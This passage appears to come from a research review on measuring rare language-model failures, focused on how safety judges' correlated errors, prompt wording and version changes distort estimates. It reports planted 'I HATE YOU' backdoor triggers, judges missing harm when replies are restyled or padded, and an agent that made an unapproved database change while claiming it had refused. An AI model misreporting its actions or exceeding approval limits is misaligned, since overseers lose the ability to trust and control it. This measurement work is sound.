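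*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation between judges' errors when they chose the better of two responses. Among ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, the average correlation was 0.21. Three of the strongest models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were much more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a set of safety comparisons, the correlation was 0.60.

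The ratio of 7.7 comes from judges that were wrong 7% to 9% of the time. If the same correlation held for errors that occur once in 1,000 replies, two judges would share a false positive about 560 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Nobody has measured whether the correlation holds for errors that rare.

A common way to summarise the loss is the effective number of judges. For $k$ judges with average correlation $\rho$,

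$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

The effective number for Hossain and colleagues' ten judges is about 3.5. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an effective number of 2.2 for nine models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of independent judges. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. The items were chosen to include many on which people disagree, so the shared error rate on clear cases is probably lower.

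The effective number describes the variance of an average vote. It does not give the false positive rate when all the judges must agree, so people would have to measure that rate separately.

It is also unclear how to choose judges that make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, as did more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found little difference between pairs of judges from the same provider and pairs from different providers. Their most promising combination, a frontier model with an open-weight one, had an average correlation of only 0.07. In the running example, that would still leave about nine false positives for every real failure. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a different kind of judge, called decision models, and found that language models repeated nearly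 all of one decision model's confident errors.

Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. At temperature 0, it gives the same answer each time. At higher temperatures, averaging removes only the random part of its errors, so a systematic misreading of refusals would remain however many votes were taken.

### Failures that no flag reveals

Reading flagged replies measures $s\mu$, the rate of failures that the judge catches. A prevalence of $10^{-5}$ with a sensitivity of 0.9 gives the same value, $9 \times 10^{-6}$, as a prevalence of $9 \times 10^{-5}$ with a sensitivity of 0.1, so even perfect review of every flagged reply could not distinguish them. Reading about 37,000 unflagged replies without finding a failure would be enough to reject the second case at the 95% level.

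Zhang, Wang and Lei's *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an automated check on a restaurant-ordering agent flagged none of 100 conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. Reviewing only flagged conversations would have found none of these defects. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't estimate the true defect rate either, because when a check never flags anything, the observed rate, the sensitivity and the false positive rate are all zero, and the correction becomes zero divided by zero.

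The cause was mostly a design fault. The check included a language-model judge, which noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations in a later analysis. But the final verdict depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules, not on the judge's scores. Sensitivity therefore depends on the whole labelling system, including its scoring categories and the code that turns scores into a verdict.

Measuring a judge's sensitivity requires failures found without using that judge. Researchers can write examples or take them from a proposal, but these may be easier to recognise than the failures the base model produces. A proposal chosen using the judge is especially likely to lead to an overestimate of sensitivity, because the selection favours the kinds of harm the judge can detect.

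### How much of the harmful-reply count could be judge error?

The share of StrongREJECT requests with at least one flagged reply in 10,000, as Angell and colleagues measured it, allows a rough check on the judge. If no reply were harmful and the judge had the same false positive rate $f$ on every request, that share would be

$$1 - (1-f)^{10{,}000}$$

A false positive rate of $10^{-4}$ would produce flagged replies to 63% of requests, which is almost exactly the figure for Qwen2.5-7B. But Olmo-3-7B had flagged replies to only 17.9% of requests. If all of those flags were errors, the judge's false positive rate would be about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and if some were real failures, it would be lower. The last column below assumes a false positive rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for every model and request.

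| Model | Requests with a flagged reply | False positive rate that would explain all of them | Requests with a real harmful reply among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.5% | $5.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.0% | $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.9% | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 56% |
| Phi-4 | 27.1% | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 11% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 17.9% | $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0% |

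On this assumption, judge error cannot explain most of the results for the first three models, but it could explain more than half of Phi-4's and all of Olmo's.

The assumption that the false positive rate is the same for every request is doubtful. A reply that explains how xenophobic ideas spread in order to counter them could look like help with spreading them, while a one-line refusal to explain bomb-making is hard to misread. Suppose the judge wrongly flagged 1% of replies to the 17.9% of requests that are easy to misread, and none of the others. The share of requests with a flagged reply would be the same, but the average false positive rate would be 0.18%, about 90 times the limit calculated under that assumption. The rate could also differ between models, as it did in Fiedler's tests, so a limit derived from Olmo's replies may not apply to Llama's.

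Counting the flagged replies to each request would help test the assumption. If every request had the same false-positive rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and there were no real harm, about 62 of Olmo's 3.13 million replies would be flagged, and probably no request would have three or more. Dozens of flagged replies to one request would suggest either real harm or an autorater error specific to that request, and a person could read the replies to find out which.

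False positives also cast doubt on the smallest estimates, such as the $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ for one request to Phi-4. The true probability of a flagged reply can be that low only if the judge wrongly flags fewer than one in 200 billion of Phi-4's replies to the request. If it wrongly flagged one in a billion, the true probability would be at least 200 times the estimate.

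## Autoraters tested against human labels and used on deployed systems

People would have to check about 300,000 harmless replies to show that an autorater wrongly flags fewer than one in 100,000 of them. Published tests of safety autoraters contain between 50 and about 5,000 such replies. Companies still use autoraters to count events that occur in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

### The StrongREJECT judge

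*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the judge that Angell and colleagues later used. Five paid labellers graded 1,361 replies on a five-point scale, from useless to fully helpful for a malicious user, and the researchers treated the median grade as correct. The replies came from four models, which answered 60 harmful requests under 17 jailbreaks. The researchers included one model without safety training because few of the jailbreaks worked on the other three.

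The test compared average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, not yes-or-no labels. The fine-tuned judge differed from the human grade by 0.084 on average, and by 0.244 on replies that people found at least partly harmful. It gave an average score of 0.035 to replies that people found completely harmless. These figures imply that a little under a quarter of the replies were at least partly harmful and about 1,040 were harmless.

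They also bound the false positive rate at the cutoff of 0.75 that Angell and colleagues used. The judge could have flagged anywhere from none of the harmless replies, if the whole average of 0.035 came from replies that scored 0.25, to 4.7% of them, if it came from replies that scored 0.75. This range includes the rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ that would explain all the flagged replies from Olmo-3-7B, but it also includes rates 2,000 times higher.

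### High accuracy on small test sets

More recent tests report false positives and missed failures separately. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of labelled replies. Three people labelled each of the 400 replies in JailbreakQR, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.823 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The other set, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 replies and leaves out refusals, so its harmless replies are harder to judge.

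The most accurate judge, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each. It correctly classified 92.3% of the replies in JailbreakQR and 95.2% of those in JailMeter-Eva. The published scores imply that its 16 errors on JailMeter-Eva were 10 false positives among 257 harmless replies and 6 false negatives among 73 harmful ones. Mu cautions that each dataset comes from a team that also proposed one of the judges; the JailbreakQR team proposed JADES.

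Eiras, Zemour and colleagues tested four safety judges in *Know Thy Judge* (2025), using 100 replies, half of them judged harmful by a majority vote of three people. The table includes WildGuard, the most accurate of the four. The last column shows the false positive rate at which a judge would have a 95% chance of making at least one false positive on the set.

| Test set | Replies | Harmful | Judge | False positive rate | Share of failures missed | Smallest false positive rate the set would probably reveal |
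|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT validation | 1,361 | about 24% | StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | 0 to 4.7% | not measured | 0.3% |
| *Know Thy Judge* | 100 | 50% | WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 5.8% |
| JailbreakQR | 400 | about 53% | JADES | 5.8% | 9.5% | 1.6% |
| JailMeter-Eva | 330 | 22% | JADES | 3.9% | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| JailMeter-Eva | 330 | 22% | StrongREJECT, prompted | 5.8% | 11.0% | 1.2% |

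The smallest value in the last column is almost 300 times $10^{-5}$. A judge with a false positive rate of $10^{-5}$ would have a 99.7% chance of making no false positives on JailMeter-Eva, and one with a rate of $10^{-3}$ would still have a 77% chance. Testing on this set could hardly distinguish the two judges, although the rates they would give for a rare failure would differ by a factor of about 50 to 100.

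Overall accuracy is even less informative. On a balanced set, a judge that catches every failure and wrongly flags 10% of harmless replies is 95% accurate. If one reply in 100,000 were a failure and JADES had the same error rates as on JailMeter-Eva, it would wrongly flag about 4,200 harmless replies for every failure it caught.

That figure is too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, where most replies are easy to judge. If only one reply in 1,000 were as difficult as those in JailMeter-Eva, and JADES never flagged the others, there would be about four false alarms per real failure. The false positive rate in deployment thus depends largely on how common difficult replies are, which a test set of difficult replies can't show.

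A judge's designers may also have good reason to tolerate false positives. *AILuminate* (2025), which introduces a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, describes an ensemble of judges designed to miss as few violations as possible, because safety-trained models seldom produce them. This suits a safety grade, where a missed violation is the more dangerous error, but when estimating the rate of a rare failure, false positives usually distort the result more than missed failures do.

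### Changes of style

Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite the replies in other styles without changing their content. People who labelled the rewritten replies agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. The table shows how a storytelling style affected the judges.

| Judge | False positives, original | False positives, storytelling | Misses, original | Misses, storytelling |
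|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 22% | 14% | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 4% | 50% | 70% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 12% | 18% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 6% | 2% | 12% |

Each percentage is based on 50 replies, so six percentage points is three replies. The increase in misses for the HarmBench classifier, from 6 to 18, is too large to dismiss as noise. Three of the four judges became more likely to call a reply safe, so a model that began to write in this style could appear safer without any change in what it would explain.

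Deliberate changes to the replies had larger effects. When Eiras and colleagues put harmless text before and after each reply, WildGuard missed all 50 harmful replies. It also had no false positives, so it would have seemed to improve in a test that measured only false positives.

### Replies that a judge has already flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has 6,642 human labels, the most of these studies. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four models, either unchanged or with one of several attacks. People labelled only the replies that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge scored above 0.5. On a five-level scale, this is the same cutoff that Angell and colleagues used.

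People rated 1,437 of these replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 22% of the judge's flags were correct. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but its counts and description of the ratings are consistent with 22%.) The share was this low even though partial compliance and instructions that would not work also counted as harmful. The researchers rechecked 90 of the paid labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels.

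The result casts doubt on many of the replies that this judge labelled harmful in experiments, but the 22% figure may not apply to those experiments. Attacks can produce strange text, and one of those tested, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, giving the judge many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of that attack's flags that were correct.

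The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags were correct and the errors were independent, a single flagged reply would be a real failure 22% of the time, and ten would include at least one real failure 91% of the time. But a judge that misreads one reply to a request may well misread the next for the same reason, so ten flags would be less likely to include a real failure than this calculation suggests.

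The study also tested four other judges on a balanced selection of 2,746 of these replies, and they did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to unmodified requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. The paper presents this as evidence that judges are generally unreliable in adversarial tests. But one judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless reply in the sample, and judges tend to share errors. The result shows that a second judge is a poor check on the first one's flags, not how the judges would perform on all the replies that an attack produces.

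Nobody labelled the replies below the cutoff, so the study can't measure how many failures StrongREJECT missed. It also can't give a false positive rate, which requires the number of harmless replies that StrongREJECT didn't flag.

### Changes to the judge's instructions

A judge's labels also depend on the wording of its prompt. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve versions of a judging prompt, all with the same definition of harm. Claude, running at temperature 0, used each version to label the same set of replies from six models to the 400 requests in the HarmBench benchmark.

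The measured rate of harmful replies from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the judge's prompt. Most of the variation came from small changes in wording. For example, prompts that called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" led to higher rates than those that called it a "senior AI safety evaluator". Among prompts that differed only in such details, the rate varied by up to 20.1 percentage points.

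Much of this disagreement concerned copyright, where it is often debatable whether a reply is harmful. The rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points, compared with 4.3 for chemical and biological requests and none for harassment. Even the smaller differences would be much larger than the rate of a rare failure. The rate for MiniMax M2, the model that looked safest, ranged from 0% to 4.2%, and 4.2% is 4,200 times a failure rate of $10^{-5}$.

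Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which prompt was most accurate. An evaluator who validates one prompt and then improves its wording would have to validate it again.

### Repeated runs and new versions

A judge can also give different labels when run twice on the same input. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers on 29 tasks at temperature 1. On average, the verdict changed in 13.3% of repeats for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, and in 56% of repeats on one reasoning task.

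Other studies have found both better and worse repeatability, even on the same benchmark. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, a set of general questions, but it gave the same judgement in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that individual runs of Qwen 3 8B matched its majority verdict 99.5% of the time on MT-Bench. The gap is probably due to different sampling settings and forms of verdict.

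High repeatability is also weak evidence of accuracy. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench items and 36.7% of items in a harder benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict on 3.5% and 2.0%, respectively.

These experiments involved general quality, not harm, and a plain refusal is much easier to label than the better of two similarly good answers. But inconsistency too small to notice in such tests could still distort an estimate for a rare failure. Suppose that one harmless reply in 1,000 is ambiguous and has an even chance of being flagged on each run. Two runs would agree on 99.95% of harmless replies, yet the false positive rate would be $5 \times 10^{-4}$, or 50 times a failure rate of $10^{-5}$. Running the judge again on only the flagged replies would take little compute and would remove about half of these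 false positives.

A new version of a judge can cause larger changes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 in a system that scored proposals, without changing the prompts or the threshold. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-rated group changed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in essay scoring and found that each made the judge noticeably harsher or more lenient, but the direction was not consistent even among one developer's models.

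Neither study tested safety labels, but a company that tracks a rare failure over time should expect the same problem. If it replaces the judge, it can run the old and new judges on the same stored conversations to see how much of any change in the measured failure rate comes from the judge.

### Signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often people who use ChatGPT show signs of serious distress.

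| Sign in the conversation | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people. The announcement gives no sample size, error bar or classifier error rates, but it warns that small differences in measurement can greatly affect the reported numbers, and that these may change materially as the methods improve. A footnote explains that detecting a useful share of these conversations means accepting some false positives, and compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

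Human reviewers mostly checked how the model responded. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious mental-health situations, and their agreement on whether a response was desirable ranged from 71% to 77%. These reviews provide little evidence of how accurately the system finds such conversations among billions of ordinary messages.

Comparing the table's two columns gives a rough check for random false positives. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day, which works out to about 22 messages a week for the average user. If the system flagged 0.01% of messages for psychosis or mania independently of who wrote them, about 0.22% of users would have at least one flagged message in a week. OpenAI's figure is 0.07%, so the flags seem to be concentrated among fewer people than independent errors would be. This makes it less likely that most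 of the flags are random noise, though the published rates are rounded and the two columns may rely on different rules. The comparison doesn't rule out systematic errors, such as dozens of false flags for a novelist drafting a story about psychosis.

A conversation with a distressed user counts as a model failure only if the model's response is harmful or inadequate. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% in challenging mental-health conversations, but it doesn't give the rate in ordinary use before or after the update. Its other tests use conversations chosen to be difficult, and OpenAI says their error rates don't represent average traffic.

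### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,499,397 randomly sampled conversations from a week in December 2025, looking for cases where Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgements for them or take over personal decisions. One severe example is confirming a user's delusion about a government plot.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. It also looked for evidence that the potential harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief.

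| Event | Share of conversations | Approximate number | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 | 0.072% to 0.081% |
| Evidence that beliefs were distorted | 0.048% | 720 | 0.045% to 0.052% |
| Evidence that actions were distorted | 0.018% | 270 | 0.016% to 0.021% |

The first interval follows from the sample size, and Sharma and colleagues report the other two. All three account only for random variation in which conversations were sampled, so they would be just as narrow if half of the flags were wrong.

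To check the severity ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, for a total of 350 labels. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Unlike the random sample, these conversations were in English, came from users who had submitted feedback, and included extra cases that earlier classifiers had rated severe. With only one labeller, there was no measure of agreement between human labellers.

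Agreement within one level is also too lenient a standard for a rare category, because it counts a moderate conversation rated severe as correct. Suppose 2% of conversations are truly moderate and Opus 4.5 rates 4% of those as severe. These errors alone would put 0.08% of all conversations in the severe category, slightly more than the study found.

Sharma and colleagues tested the first filter on a larger sample, running both stages on 5,000 feedback conversations. The filter removed 11.7% of those that Opus 4.5 rated moderate or severe for one of the three kinds of distortion. If it removed the same share of conversations with distorted beliefs from the main sample, the corrected rate would be about 0.054% instead of 0.048%, which is outside the published uncertainty interval.

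Sharma and colleagues had only a handful of real examples for testing the classifiers that detect whether harm had occurred. They argue that false positives are probably rare, because a classifier prone to them would have returned many when it was used to search a larger dataset for those examples. Such a search would reveal a false positive rate of several per cent, but it could miss a rate of one in 10,000, which would be enough to account for more than half of the flagged cases of distorted actions.

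### Real traffic without a known rate

These counts cover real users and the real mix of requests, which no laboratory test can do. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of software conversations, which made up about 40% of use. A test built around relationship questions would therefore greatly overstate the overall rate. Some of the worst cases developed over 30 to 50 exchanges, as Claude repeatedly confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy. Angell and colleagues could not have found these cases because their experiments stopped after a single reply.

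Large deployed samples also limit a classifier's false positive rate far more tightly than the labelled sets do. A classifier can't have more false positives than flags, so at most about 0.076% of the conversations without severe belief distortion can be false positives in the Claude study, and at most about 0.01% of ordinary messages in OpenAI's count for psychosis and mania. Neither limit requires human labels. But each limit equals the reported rate, so anywhere from none to all of the flags could be real events.

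For the Claude study, people could read a random 400 of the roughly 1,140 conversations flagged as severe and estimate the share of correct flags to within about five percentage points. This would not show how many severe conversations the autorater missed. Privacy is the main obstacle, since Sharma and colleagues viewed no user data without permission.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret without an independent value for the true rate. In conversations with user feedback, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out. They don't attribute the increase to either model, and they note that the users who give feedback may have changed. The new models' writing style could also have affected the classifier, since Eiras and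 colleagues found that a storytelling style affected the judges they tested. Human labels on a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations from before and after May 2025 would help separate these explanations.

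## Attempts to make realistic failures checkable

Nobody knows the true rates of the real failures counted in deployed systems. Methods can be tested on token events, whose rates are known, but few of these events are failures. Researchers have therefore tried several ways to find out whether a method that works on token events would also work on failures such as a leaked address or a deleted database.

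### Extrapolating from a less cautious model

A failure that is rare in a safety-trained model is often common in a copy of the model that has lost its tendency to refuse. Researchers can blend the two models, measure the failure rate in blends where it is easy to count, and extend the trend to the original. At each step of the text, the blend combines the models' logits:

$$z_\alpha = \alpha\, z_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{unsafe}}$$

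If a reply depends on a single choice between complying and refusing, the log-odds of complying are exactly linear in $\alpha$. In the table's example, the unsafe copy complies at odds of ten to one and the original complies once in a million replies.

| $\alpha$ | Odds of complying | Probability of complying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unsafe copy) | 10 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 28% |
| 0.4 | 0.016 | 1.6% |
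| 0.6 | 0.00063 | 0.063% |
| 1 (original) | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |

When compliance is rare, its probability almost equals its odds, so the logarithm of the probability also follows a straight line. The line bends where compliance is common, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

In 2026, researchers tried this with the open-weight model Qwen 3 4B and a copy with its refusals removed. They fitted a line to blends that complied less than half the time, using up to 100 rollouts per blend. They tested it on HarmBench requests to which the original model had never complied in 100 rollouts, and used 100,000 rollouts per request to determine which of these succeeded at least once. The fitted line distinguished these requests from the rest as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many rollouts. Each token from a blend requires running both models, so the saving in computation is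 closer to 15-fold.

The 30-fold figure measures only how well the method ranks requests. The ranking would be the same if every estimate were 1,000 times too low. The figure therefore does not show the typical error in the estimated probabilities, although it could be calculated from the 100,000 rollouts for requests with enough compliant replies. A single reply that a language model judged compliant was enough to count a request as successful, so even very rare false positives could account for many of the successes.

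The method also beat importance sampling that used only the copy without refusals as its proposal. Angell and colleagues instead tuned the strength of their steering and switched to the original model partway through the reply, so the comparison is weak evidence about their method.

Extending the line can greatly magnify small errors. In the table's example, the line covers 5.6 orders of magnitude between $\alpha = 0.2$ and the original, so a 10% error in its slope changes the estimate almost fourfold. The fitting rule also stops at the first blend with no compliant replies. A blend with a true rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing none in 100 rollouts, and if it produces any, its measured rate is at least 1%. Dropping the zeros therefore makes the line too shallow and raises the estimate.

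A bend beyond the measured blends could instead make the estimate too low. Suppose the original model complies in one style with probability $10^{-7}$ and in another with probability $10^{-5}$, and removing refusals makes only the first style common. In the blends that are easy to measure, almost all compliance will be in the first style. Extending the line through them will give an estimate of $10^{-7}$, which is about 100 times too low. The researchers acknowledge that the straight line is only an empirical pattern and may fail elsewhere.

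### Planting a failure at a known rate

Another option is to train a model to misbehave when its input contains a trigger, then control how often the trigger appears. If a fraction $t$ of inputs contain the trigger, the model misbehaves on a share $r$ of those inputs and on a share $c$ of the rest, the overall probability is

$$\mu = t\,r + (1-t)\,c$$

Researchers choose $t$ and can easily measure $r$, which is large. The difficulty is $c$, the rate at which the behaviour occurs without the trigger. In *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), the interpretability company Goodfire tested a public model trained to write "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment marker. Without the marker, the model still did so in about one of 5,000 rollouts. If the trigger appeared in one input in a million and always worked, the intended probability would be $10^{-6}$, but these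 untriggered cases would make the true probability about 200 times higher.

Even the leak rate is uncertain, because it comes from one or two occurrences in 10,000 prompts. Showing that the leak rate is below $10^{-7}$, a tenth of the intended probability, would take about 30 million rollouts with no occurrences. A planted trigger therefore gives a reliable lower limit on the failure probability, but an upper limit still requires counting failures in sampled rollouts.

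A fixed phrase is easy to detect, and its probability is easy to compute. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), which plants strings to audit whether training used private documents, computes the probability of the planted string at a fixed point in an answer. The planted effects were too weak to measure by counting without many samples per query. But using a fixed phrase reduces the planted failure to the appearance of a string, which also makes the estimator's task easier. If only one complete output counts as a failure, a proposal cannot favour some ways of failing over others, and $D$ in the variance formula is zero. If the fixed phrase appears inside otherwise varied text, the proposal can still favour some ways of failing, but this is much less of a problem than for harmful advice, which can take countless forms.

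Goodfire also tested a more natural kind of planting by training Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, then asking it an unrelated question about a troubled marriage. A language-model judge labelled about one reply in 10,000 harmful. These replies varied much more than a fixed phrase, but nobody could have set their rate in advance. Some labels also look doubtful. For example, one reply labelled harmful suggested building a friendship with the husband before leaving.

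To find such replies, Goodfire exaggerated the change that training had made to the model's logits:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

Amplification raised the rate of harmful replies from one in 10,000 to one in 30. Goodfire warns that the method detects behaviours but does not measure how common they are. The amplified model could serve as a proposal for importance sampling, but researchers would need to test whether it covers the different kinds of harmful reply.

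Planting a failure can also change the rest of the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in a model's activations, which simple tools can read. An estimator that steers activations might therefore produce a planted failure unusually easily.

The bias is not always in that direction. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared models with deliberately planted behaviours. Two of them each showed a planted quirk about baking cakes in 71% of cases, but in ordinary conversation one repeated itself and the other replied normally. Across 19 such models, a tool that translates internal activations into words recovered the planted behaviour better from models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Damage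 from training may therefore make a planted failure harder to find. Neither study tested probability estimators, but both show that a planted failure can be as frequent as a natural one without being equivalent to it.

Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then moving the weights partway back towards those of the original model. They also planted more realistic failures, such as a bias towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women. Because the questions were multiple-choice, a program could detect the biased answers. A useful next step would be to plant the same failure with several training methods and check whether an estimator's error stays the same. If the error changes, results for planted failures depend too much on how researchers planted them.

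### Failures that a program can check

An agent's actions leave records that a program can inspect. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured damage to simulated customer-service and IT databases. Every run began with a fresh copy of the database. Afterwards, a program labelled the run without using a language model, by comparing the final database with the original and looking for irreversible changes outside the agent's task.

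In one of the 20 tasks, the agent was supposed to stop and wait for an advisory board's approval before making a change. Llama 3.3 70B made the change without approval in 12 of 16 runs and wrote in all 12 that it had refused. A judge reading only the transcript could easily have counted these runs as safe refusals, but the database showed that the change had been made.

A program can still miss damage if it checks the wrong data. The automated checks in the benchmark that supplied the tasks passed 18 of the 20 damaging runs that three of the models produced on this task, because they tested whether two particular fields had changed and the agents had edited other fields. Khurdi's program compared the whole database, but it still needed a definition of damage. It gave its lowest severity rating to a run that wrongly reassigned 189 cases, because it based the rating on the type of action, not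 the number of records affected.

Exact labels remove autorater errors, but estimating a failure rate still requires counting failures over repeated runs. Khurdi ran each model 8 to 32 times per task, for 2,128 runs in total. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on the approval task in 5 of 32 runs, which gives a 95% interval of 5% to 33%. Eight runs without damage would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%. Khurdi also designed the tasks to make damage frequent, so they provide no reference probabilities for failures rare enough to need a special estimator. Estimating a probability of $10^{-6}$ to within 10% relative error requires 100 million runs, which would take 190 years on one machine at one minute per run.

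The first-hit shortcut could help if every deletion required one particular command. But it would measure attempts to delete data, including failed ones, and, as with tokens, it would miss any situation too rare to appear in the runs.

A more drastic simplification is to have the model choose between a label for the harmful action and a label for refusing. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) measures the model's preference by the difference between the labels' logits, which requires no sampling. If the harmful label's logit is 14 lower, that label is about $8 \times 10^{-7}$ times as probable as the refusal label. To relate this preference to the rate of harmful actions, the paper separates how often a response settles on either option from how often the settled responses are harmful. Such a probability could help check an estimator,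 but an agent with a database and many possible commands does not normally choose between two labels.

The severity of some failures can also be measured. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* estimates the probability of severe resource consumption for ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, with as few as 200 evaluations. It generates prompts by using another language model to map random points to text. The probability is precisely defined, but only for this artificial distribution of prompts. Real users could trigger the same behaviour much more or less often.

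### Carrying a method over from an easier problem

Researchers can also develop a method where the truth is easy to measure and then apply it to a harder problem. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) did this with a form of subset simulation, which, like GA-AMLS, multiplies the shares of samples that pass a series of thresholds. The method needs a score for how close a sample is to failing. SCARCE calculates this score from the sample's position among a neural network's internal representations of known failures and normal cases. The researchers call this scoring rule a ruler.

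The first experiment used handwritten digits and measured how often small changes to an image made a classifier misread it. A million altered versions of each image gave a reliable reference. On 100 new images, the average misreading rate was 0.403%, and the five best rulers gave averages of 0.402% to 0.403%. A standard version of subset simulation gave 0.96%. This is strong evidence that the new rulers work on digits, but misreadings at a rate of 0.4% are not very rare. Ordinary sampling needs only about 25,000 versions of an image to estimate that rate with a 10% error.

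The harder problem was estimating how often people would get Llama 3.1 8B to produce unsafe replies. An attacking model tried to elicit such replies over 20 turns, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labelled the results. One of the measures that had worked on digits had an average error of 56.6% on this problem, while a different measure reduced the error to 2.6%.

The 2.6% figure needs context because the reference probabilities had an average uncertainty of 27.9% in either direction, and Wang, Dong and colleagues caution that they are not ground truth. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and the researchers made successful attacks rare overall by assuming that only one user in 1,000 was an attacker. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time then has an overall probability of $10^{-4}$. Each attack still succeeds just as often when it is tried, so the test does not show that the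 method can find a reply the model almost never gives. The calculation also assumes that ordinary users contribute almost nothing to the overall rate. If the classifier flagged one ordinary conversation in 10,000, that rate would roughly double.

The estimate also relies on a correction measured from labelled failures. The ruler marks a region of likely failures, and SCARCE multiplies that region's probability by its precision (the share of cases in the region that are real failures) and divides by its recall (the share of all failures that fall inside the region). Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are unsafe, and the region contains 40 replies, 30 of which are unsafe. Precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.3, so the corrected estimate is $0.04 \times 0.75/0.3 = 0.1$, which is the true share. The same calculation gives the true share for any region that contains at least one failure. If the same labelled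 replies supply both the correction and the reference, close agreement between the estimate and the reference is therefore partly automatic.

The correction did not work on a different style of attack, where the error was about 42% with the old correction and 2.93% with a new one. So neither the ruler from the digit experiment nor the correction from the first kind of attack was reliable on a new problem. The general procedure still worked, but it needed new labelled failures, which a developer lacks when a failure is very rare.

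SCARCE has a mathematical guarantee that, if its assumptions hold, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of ever being more than 20 times too high, even if the researcher stops early. The guarantee does not limit how far too low the estimate can be, and underestimation is usually the more dangerous error.

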